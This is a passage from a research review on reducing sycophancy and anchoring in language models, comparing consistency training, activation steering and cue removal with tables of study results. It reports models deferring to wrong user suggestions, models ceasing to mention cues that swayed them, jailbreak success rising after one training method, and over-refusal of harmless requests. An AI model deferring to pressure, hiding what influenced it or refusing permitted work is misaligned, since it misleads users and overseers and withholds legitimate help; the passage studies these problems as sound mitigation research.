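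Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the method to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). The table shows how often each model chose a wrong answer the user had suggested, and how accurate it was on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Chose the suggested answer, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
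| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The models would have chosen some of these wrong answers without the cue, so the training removed a larger share of the cue's effect than the percentages show. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved least but also had the least room to improve.

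The benefit does not always carry over to other cues. Imran and colleagues trained two models with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on five others. The training reduced the average effect of those five in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT OSS 20B. It made GPT OSS 20B more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the researchers had presented as the model's own earlier reply.

Both models also became less likely to mention a cue when it had changed their answer. This side effect is predictable, because the models were trained to reproduce whole responses to prompts that contained no cue. This omission makes the remaining influence harder for people to detect.

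To avoid this, Imran and colleagues developed a version that rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning. If a model picks an option 40 per cent of the time with a cue and 5 per cent without it, the training pushes the first rate towards the second. This reduced the average effect of the five other cues in both models, without making the models mention them less. The new version needed only 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but the model had to answer each one 256 times, for a total of more than 16,000 answers.

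Training can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. This removed 58 per cent of the effect of sycophantic cues, although the jailbreaks still worked about half the time. When they instead trained the model to stay calm after repeated rejections by a user, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49 to 87 per cent.

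### Does training make models reject valid corrections?

Consistency training teaches a model to treat a cue as uninformative. This is right when the cue is a random number or a suggested answer picked at random from four options. But a model that learned to ignore every suggestion would also ignore evidence from users who are usually right.

Other kinds of training against sycophancy have had this effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the right answer but expressed uncertainty. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these corrections, while models trained with a reasoning-based method accepted 64.8 to 79.6 per cent. However, every suggestion was correct, so a model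 that agreed with everything would have scored 100 per cent.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, which separated pressure from evidence. After a right answer, the user only objected and suggested a wrong one. After a wrong answer, the model saw a reference note supporting the right one. The researchers trained four small models to resist the objections.

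The results depended on the questions. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself after seeing evidence 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, it gave in 41.9 points less often and corrected itself 9.6 points more often. Training the models on both resisting pressure and accepting correction reduced the conflict between the two skills but did not remove it.

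Ma and colleagues did not test consistency training, so its effect on valid corrections is still uncertain. Some evidence suggests that it can make models too cautious in another way. After Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way to resist jailbreaks, the model answered 73.1 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 98.1 per cent.

### Changing internal activations

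The evidence on changing activations to reduce anchoring comes from experiments designed to locate the effect rather than remedy it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, resetting selected connections to the values they had without the anchor recovered most of the correct answer's lead. But the researchers got those values by running the model on a prompt without the anchor, and anyone who can do that could use the answer to that prompt instead.

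The same limitation applies to a test of sycophancy by Irpan and colleagues. They replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with those from a prompt without the user's suggestion, which raised the share of answers that avoided the suggested option from 49 to 86 per cent. Replacing the activations in only one layer raised it to 65 per cent. They then trained models to produce the same activations with the suggestion as without it. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training on answers did, but in Gemini 2.5 Flash the benefit was under one percentage point and accuracy fell from 90.3 to 87.8 per cent.

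Activation steering does not need a cue-free prompt for each new question. Researchers calculate the average change that a cue makes to a model's activations over many examples, then subtract it while the model answers:

steered activation = original activation − strength × average change caused by the cue

Subtracting the average change caused by pressure can also suppress useful behaviour. Ma and colleagues compared the direction of this change with that of the average change caused by evidence and found a similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Subtracting one unit along the pressure direction therefore also removes about 0.6 units along the evidence direction.

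The researchers tried to solve this by removing the part that the two directions share. The number of settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing deference to pressure rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave in to pressure 9.4 points less often and corrected itself 4.5 points more often. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the best of many settings on a single dataset.

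*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that steering a model against sycophancy can also suppress its correction of its own mistakes. The size of this effect depends on how much the model may write before answering. Steering can also disturb unrelated abilities. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduced this damage by choosing changes that account for how the model's activations normally vary.

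Steering against anchors has an extra difficulty, because anchors can push estimates up or down. A change that always lowers estimates would help after a high anchor but worsen the bias after a low one. Steering would have to weaken the anchor's influence in both directions, perhaps through the connections that high and low anchors share.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cost | What developers must know about the cue | Risk of ignoring good evidence |
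|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue | At least one extra answer if the model has already seen the cue | Where it is in the prompt | Certain if the cue is informative |
| Balancing | Two answers per question | Its value, and roughly what the model would say without it | High, because the opposite cue cancels the evidence |
| Consistency training | Thousands of training answers, but nothing extra per question | Examples of similar cues | Probably substantial, but not measured directly |
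| Steering | Example prompts and access to the model's activations | Examples of similar cues | Substantial in tests on sycophancy |

For an irrelevant number in a known place, removal is the best choice. For an informative anchor, developers could hide the number from the model but still use it in the final calculation. Suppose the model's blind estimate is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a source says 130, with a standard deviation of 20. The model's estimate is then four times as precise, so the best combination is:

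(4 × 100 + 1 × 130) ÷ 5 = 106

The two standard deviations should come from past errors on similar questions. The spread of a model's repeated answers is not a good substitute, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.
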